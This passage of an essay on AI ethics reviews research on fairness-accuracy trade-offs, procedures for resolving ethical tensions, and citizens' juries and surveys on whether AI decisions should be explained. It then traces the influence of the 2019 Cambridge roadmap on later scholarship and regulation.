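Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object that researchers too often assume that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. These researchers write about the "cost of fairness" and rarely about the cost of accuracy, so they treat fairness as the value that needs justifying. "Accuracy" usually means agreement with past records, which may be wrong. If lenders marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that repeats the mistake scores as accurate. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via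 Pre-processing* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers tested models against simulated fair records and found that accuracy and fairness rose together.

Evidence from public programmes also shows that the loss can be tiny. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings in which an organisation could help only a limited number of people or places: mental health outreach to people at risk of jail in Kansas, housing inspections in California, support for pupils likely to drop out in El Salvador, and American school projects seeking donations. Under the original models, the programmes would have reached some groups much more often than others with the same need. The researchers gave each group its own cut-off score so that a programme would reach the same share of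 those in need in every group. The share of correct selections changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting. These programmes hand out help, however, and a wrong selection wastes a visit or a place, whereas a wrong decision in a bail hearing can keep someone in jail.

Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found that accuracy and fairness usually improved together in American property tax valuations, where officials tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. Using data on 26 million sales, they compared simple valuation models with models that had more facts about each property. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. When they added census data to officials' existing valuations, both improved in 229 of the 238 counties with significant changes.

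Property tax is a favourable case for improving accuracy and fairness together, because a perfectly accurate valuation is also perfectly fair under the definition of fairness used, and existing valuations leave much room for improvement. Even so, correcting only some of the errors can make the tax less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive homes appealed against their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest, so successful appeals corrected real errors mostly for the rich.

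*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), by contrast, reports a trade-off on all four of its datasets, including COMPAS. Accuracy held fairly steady under light pressure towards fairness but fell visibly under heavy pressure. Adjusting cut-offs does not always make a tool fairer. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one such method in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education. It usually reduced disparities where they were large, but increased them in three of the four cases that were nearly fair to begin with.

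Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers changed different things. If they keep the same data and the same type of model and add a fairness requirement, the best model that meets it cannot fit those data better than the best model without it. Smith and colleagues added information, which can improve both accuracy and fairness. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) makes the sweeping statement that building in fairness "never improves accuracy, and typically hinders it". This reasonably summarises what happens when engineers constrain a finished design, but it is a poor reason not to look for better data. For most uses, then, accuracy against fairness looks like a dilemma in practice, and somebody has to measure its size case by case.

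That statement is one entry in a catalogue of ten interactions between accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. The catalogue is more useful where it shows that values can support each other. For example, openness about how a system works can expose unfairness and create pressure to fix it, though it can also help people cheat the system.

### Settling the trade-offs that remain

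Governments and companies usually settle trade-offs by cost-benefit analysis, which converts every gain and loss into one unit, such as money, and compares the totals. Whittlestone and colleagues accept that this is transparent and produces useful information, but they do not want decisions to rest on it alone. They argue that it leaves political choices to technicians, that values are too vague to measure, that the numbers can hide controversial judgments, and that putting a price on something can change how people regard it. In the bail case, an analyst would have to decide how many wrongful detentions are worth one prevented crime. That is a moral judgment, but in a spreadsheet it would look like a technical estimate. This is a good argument against basing the decision only on the total, though it doesn't rule out doing the calculation.

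The Nuffield roadmap favours inclusive public deliberation, in which citizens weigh the question with help from experts and moderators. This process should let everyone affected put their case, respect people's rights and reach a result that is "at least publicly defensible", even if it is imperfect.

A survey offers some support for their doubts about a single scale. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Respondents' priorities among fairness, privacy and security depended heavily on the setting, so no fixed weighting of the three would represent them. But the survey also shows how a question can assume that one value must be sacrificed for another. One option was a hiring system that favoured nobody but gave highly incorrect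 results. After a pilot, the researchers removed the neutral answer so that people would choose. Many participants said they saw an unfair result as a failure of accuracy, which suggests they did not accept that fairness and accuracy were opposed.

Developers also need a procedure for the many smaller choices that never reach a public forum. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024), which cites the 2019 conference paper, compares five such procedures.

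| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant value | Put one value first, often the cheapest to satisfy | Leaves no room for balance |
| Risk reduction | Infringe a value to avoid a failure, then add safeguards | The safeguards may not be enough |
| Design analysis | Map how each possible model and type of data affects each value | The map soon becomes complicated |
| Scoring | Rank the options by a weighted score | The weights are subjective |
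| Principlism | Specify the principles and balance them under six conditions | Developers can still reach different answers |

"Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI" argues that no single approach suits every organisation. It recommends looking for tensions at the start of a project, setting priorities in context and recording the reasons. Scoring competing values has much the same problem as cost-benefit analysis, since somebody has to express a commitment to equality as a number.

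The six conditions, which come from Beauchamp and Childress, are the most demanding. Developers need a stronger reason for the value they favour than for the one they infringe, a realistic chance of achieving their purpose, and no morally preferable alternative. They must also infringe the other value as little as possible, limit the harm and treat those affected impartially. The Royal Free's trial would have failed the third condition because the trust had a morally preferable alternative: it could have run the trial while properly informing its patients.

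*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a framework for training people who work with AI, includes a similar check. When a measure that serves one requirement seriously undermines another, participants look for a different measure or a combination of measures. They can leave some tensions unresolved, but must explain which requirement matters most in that case and why the remaining trade-off is acceptable.

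## The call for evidence and the influence of the report

### Three kinds of evidence

The third task in the Nuffield roadmap is to gather evidence, because anyone who defends a trade-off has to know how large it is and who bears it. Whittlestone and colleagues want to know what the technology can do now and may do later, how organisations use it, whom this affects and how, and what different publics want. Their example is the conflict between better public services and privacy. Nobody had good figures for how much machine learning would improve the services or how much privacy people would lose, and it was unclear how much people valued better healthcare compared with control over their data.

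Telling a true dilemma from a dilemma in practice requires evidence about the technology. Suppose nobody can explain the most accurate tool for reading scans. Whether a hospital has to choose between accuracy and explanation depends on whether engineers could build an explainable tool that is just as accurate, and how soon. The roadmap recommends surveying many technical experts, since one researcher's idea of the state of the art may be unusual. It also recommends forecasts, so that institutions can prepare for problems that AI systems do not yet cause.

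In 2019 there was little evidence about how AI was actually being used. Debates relied on cases that journalists had uncovered and on hypothetical scenarios, so people could easily overestimate some harms and miss others. The roadmap's own invented cases have the same weakness. Whittlestone and colleagues propose mapping the uses of AI sector by sector, though they expect that some companies and public bodies will not disclose how they use it.

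The roadmap also calls for evidence about what causes the effects. In its example, an industry with few women and people of colour trains systems on data that reflect old prejudices. Courts and employers use these systems, which adds to injustice, and that injustice affects who gets to tell stories about AI and who applies to work on it. If this is right, a company that only cleans up its data leaves most of the cycle in place. But the roadmap offers the cycle as an illustration and does not measure how strong each link is.

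In a hypothetical scenario, the British government's health department is writing guidelines on how interpretable a medical algorithm must be. It has to find out which models could analyse a scan, how well people can understand each one, and how much accuracy the more understandable ones lose. It also has to consider each use separately. A loss of accuracy matters more where a wrong diagnosis can kill. An explanation matters less where doctors can test the tool's reliability in other ways, and more where they often have to justify decisions to patients. If the department ignores these details, its guidelines may be harmful or impossible to apply. A ban on every model that nobody can fully explain, which is close to what the House of Lords committee had proposed, would rule out some clearly beneficial tools.

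The department would still need to know how much patients care about explanations, and in 2019 there was little evidence about this. In work for the Royal Society in 2016 and 2017, the polling company Ipsos MORI found that 9% of people had heard of machine learning. The RSA, another British organisation, found that very few people knew how far automated decisions affected their lives. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, found that people were very concerned about companies using health data unless the public clearly benefited.

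When so few people know much about the subject, a poll mostly records first reactions. The roadmap therefore distinguishes uninformed views, which a survey can collect quickly, from informed views, which people form after learning about the question. It particularly recommends addressing trade-offs through citizen forums, in which members of the public and experts work out recommendations together.

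### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

Two such forums met in the month the roadmap came out. The British government had asked the Alan Turing Institute and the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), to write guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) describes the two citizens' juries that the regulator and a research centre for patient safety commissioned in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members and sat for five days.

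*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the juries. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to roughly match the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity and education. They also matched them on attitudes. Before the juries began, 64% of the jurors were uncomfortable with the idea of fully automating more decisions, the same share as in a national survey.

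The jurors heard one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanations, along with neutral talks on the technology and the law. They then considered four imaginary uses of AI and voted for one of three systems in each.

| Decision | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
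| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought a fast, correct decision could save a life and explanations could come later. One compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner does not need to know what order the balls came up in. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could use one to change or to challenge the decision. Jurors also suspected that the data on applicants and offenders were more subjective than medical data, and wanted explanations so that people could detect bias.

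None of the 36 jurors thought every AI decision needs an explanation in every context. Only one wanted AI to explain decisions that a human would not normally explain. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should set different rules for different fields instead of a general right to an explanation. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but the votes on the two medical cases were lopsided in both cities. The result for recruitment is less secure because 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle option, while those in Manchester split evenly between the three options.

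A bigger problem is that the organisers made up the trade-off, choosing accuracy figures that would give jurors a clear choice. The ICO acknowledges that some experts call this a false dichotomy, because even highly accurate systems can be explained in some ways. The month after the juries, the regulator and the Turing Institute discussed the results with data scientists, executives and lawyers. Some of them said that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining decisions, when the real obstacle was more likely to be cost. Van der Veer and colleagues add that a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one. The jurors therefore voted as if they had to choose between accuracy and explanation, though a real hospital may or may not face that choice. Nobody asked them whether the health service should pay for a tool that offers both.

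The set-up may also have influenced the votes. The questions encouraged jurors to imagine themselves among the majority who receive a correct decision. Some of the professionals doubted that the jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had pictured themselves as the patient with the wrong diagnosis. The witnesses for the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, but for the other two cases the jurors heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, and not from any rejected applicants or offenders.

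McGrath (2021) reanalyses the findings in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* and argues that they "might be otherwise" if one allows for ambivalence and other forms of explanation. The votes do show some ambivalence, since 13 jurors said it was at least fairly important to explain a kidney match, yet 33 chose the system that gave no explanation.

### What surveys add

Larger studies found the same mixture. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in all. In one, 170 Americans rated how important it was to be able to explain each of twenty AI systems, even if the system was accurate. The typical rating was 5 out of 5 for a system that reviews parole and 2 for one that organises photographs. In representative samples from the United States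 and Britain, the average ratings were about 3.7. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when the system distributed something scarce, such as a vaccine. But in those same cases, they put accuracy first when they had to choose between it and explanation.

That fits the juries' votes on strokes and kidneys but not their votes on offenders, where the stakes were also high. A likely reason is that the jurors did not believe in the accuracy. One wrote that accuracy mattered less in that case because the data were so subjective.

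The latest national survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), seems to contradict both results. Researchers questioned 3,513 people in the UK in October and November 2024, and 62% said that an explanation should always accompany an automated decision. Only 8% said that accuracy was more important.

However, the survey asked about automated decisions in general. Respondents learned that an explanation might not always be possible, but not how much accuracy would be lost by requiring one or whether the decision concerned a stroke or a job. The jurors knew both and had several days to think. The roadmap describes this gap between uninformed and informed views, but the results do not show how much of it comes from learning and how much from the question. Participants in the experiments by Nussberger and colleagues did not deliberate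 for days and still preferred accuracy, which suggests that a concrete choice may matter more than long study.

The survey is better evidence on what people know and what worries them. By late 2024, 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 18% knew that AI could assess people's eligibility for welfare benefits. The share concerned about that use rose from 44% to 59% over two years. Police use of facial recognition worried 39% of the public overall, but 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, a good reason to speak of "publics" in the plural. The survey also found that 83% were concerned about public bodies giving companies data about them to train AI, the kind of exchange in the roadmap's hospital case. RAi UK, a research programme on responsible AI, reports from a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults that attitudes had become more negative over three years.

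For the health department in the roadmap's scenario, these findings would count against requiring every medical algorithm to explain its decisions, because the citizens who studied that question longest rejected such a rule. The findings would not show whether a particular tool really forces a choice between accuracy and explanation. They also would not be enough to justify that choice to the one patient in twenty whom a 95% accurate system gets wrong, since that patient may have rights that a majority cannot override.

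According to the business news site TechRound, later polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 91% of people think AI systems must treat people fairly. This repeats the consensus of the 2018 lists of principles and leaves open which kind of fairness people mean. The roadmap calls public values "only one part of a more complex political process", which may also include expert advice and cost-benefit analysis, and it warns that every survey is a snapshot. Half of the respondents in 2024 did not feel that decisions about AI represented their views, so collecting opinions had not convinced them that anyone acts on those opinions.

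### Documented influence and resemblance

The clearest influence of the two 2019 texts is on other academics. By May 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted 279 citations of the conference paper. Some authors, such as Taddeo and colleagues, cite its criticism of principles. Yilma's *From Principles to Process* (2025), which compares AI principles with earlier "bills of rights" for the internet, cites it for the history of lists of AI principles and for the idea that principles give people a language in which to discuss AI. Both uses are fair to the paper's argument. Cambridge also submitted the roadmap by Whittlestone and colleagues to Britain's 2021 assessment of university research, under philosophy, which suggests that the university valued it but is not evidence that it affected policy.

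Gardam hoped the roadmap would shape the work of the Nuffield Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but it is harder to establish whether it did. The Nuffield Foundation has since funded research that fits the roadmap well, including a project on administrative fairness in the digital welfare state and a field experiment on AI, performance and well-being at work. It lists these projects without connecting them to the roadmap. The Ada Lovelace Institute studied public attitudes to facial recognition in its first year and still refers to "publics" in its surveys. But its founders gave it the task of public deliberation before the roadmap existed, and that term comes from older research on science communication.

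The roadmap cannot have inspired the citizens' juries, which took place in the month it was published, although its authors thank Alan Winfield, who argued to the juries for explanations, among others for advice. In April 2019 a European Commission expert group published ethics guidelines that, like the roadmap, discuss tensions between principles. The group had issued its first draft in December 2018, before either Cambridge text appeared, so the shared theme is weak evidence that one borrowed from the other.

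In September 2019, Mulgan's *AI ethics and the limits of code(s)* made much the same case without citing either text. Mulgan, of the British innovation foundation Nesta, wrote that principles often point in opposite directions, and that this had been a lesson of medical ethics for decades. The essay proposes "ethical strings" in place of codes. A string states that a use is acceptable under certain constraints and a certain kind of oversight, and names an event that would make everyone reconsider. This is more specific than anything in the roadmap about what a settled trade-off should look like. Several people reached the same diagnosis within a year, which suggests that the weakness of the lists was fairly obvious by then.

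### The authors' later work

Whittlestone worked with new co-authors on two questions the roadmap had left open. One was the relation between short- and longer-term research, which the roadmap had mentioned only in a footnote. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that this division treats several separate questions as one. Researchers may study present systems or much more advanced ones, immediate effects or distant ones, well-understood problems or speculative ones, and harms of every size or only extreme ones. These choices can be combined in many ways. For example, a study of how today's facial recognition could help a government stay in power for fifty years concerns a present system and a distant, extreme effect.

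The roadmap also left open who should collect the evidence. It asked researchers for information about what AI systems can do and how they affect society, but acknowledged that companies might withhold it. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments systematically measure these capabilities and effects. A government with its own measurements can check a company's claims, such as the claim that a more private design would not work.

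### More principles, and some law

People kept writing principles despite the criticism. An inventory by the research organisation AlgorithmWatch contained just over 80 sets when Mulgan wrote in September 2019. By January 2024 it contained 173, according to Yilma, who adds that people writing one set rarely respond to those who wrote another.

The European Union is the best evidence against Cave's warning that principles could distract people from regulation. Its expert group published guidelines in 2019, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force in August 2024. Yilma describes the principles as a "temporary way station" on the road to law. They did not prevent the law, although nobody can say whether it would have come sooner without them.

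Cave's worry applies better to Britain. The government published a white paper with non-binding guidance instead of a bill, and in March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that ministers had repeatedly delayed a consultation on legislation. The share of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72% in two years. The research organisation NatCen, which worked on the survey, found this view across the political spectrum. The Health Foundation was still studying the question in September 2026, when its *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) combined national polling with a public deliberation.

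None of this proves that principles caused the delay, because a government that does not want to legislate can find other reasons. A weaker version of Cave's remark, that the effort spent on the lists achieved little, is easier to defend. Mulgan thought that by 2019 the serious progress had come from journalists, activists, officials and academics who documented abuses, and hardly any from professional AI ethicists.

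Regulation also has the problem of generality that Cave and the other Cambridge researchers found in principles. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to process personal data fairly and transparently, and to give people "meaningful information" about the logic of fully automated decisions. These requirements are binding, but their wording is nearly as general as that of the lists of principles. Legislators took an explicit right to an explanation out of the law's binding articles and left it only in the introductory text, which is not binding.

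The British regulator was working under this law when it consulted the citizens' juries. Van der Veer and colleagues report that the juries' findings informed its guidance, which advises organisations to be transparent, be accountable, consider the context, and reflect on the effects on individuals and society. A hospital that follows the guidance still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.
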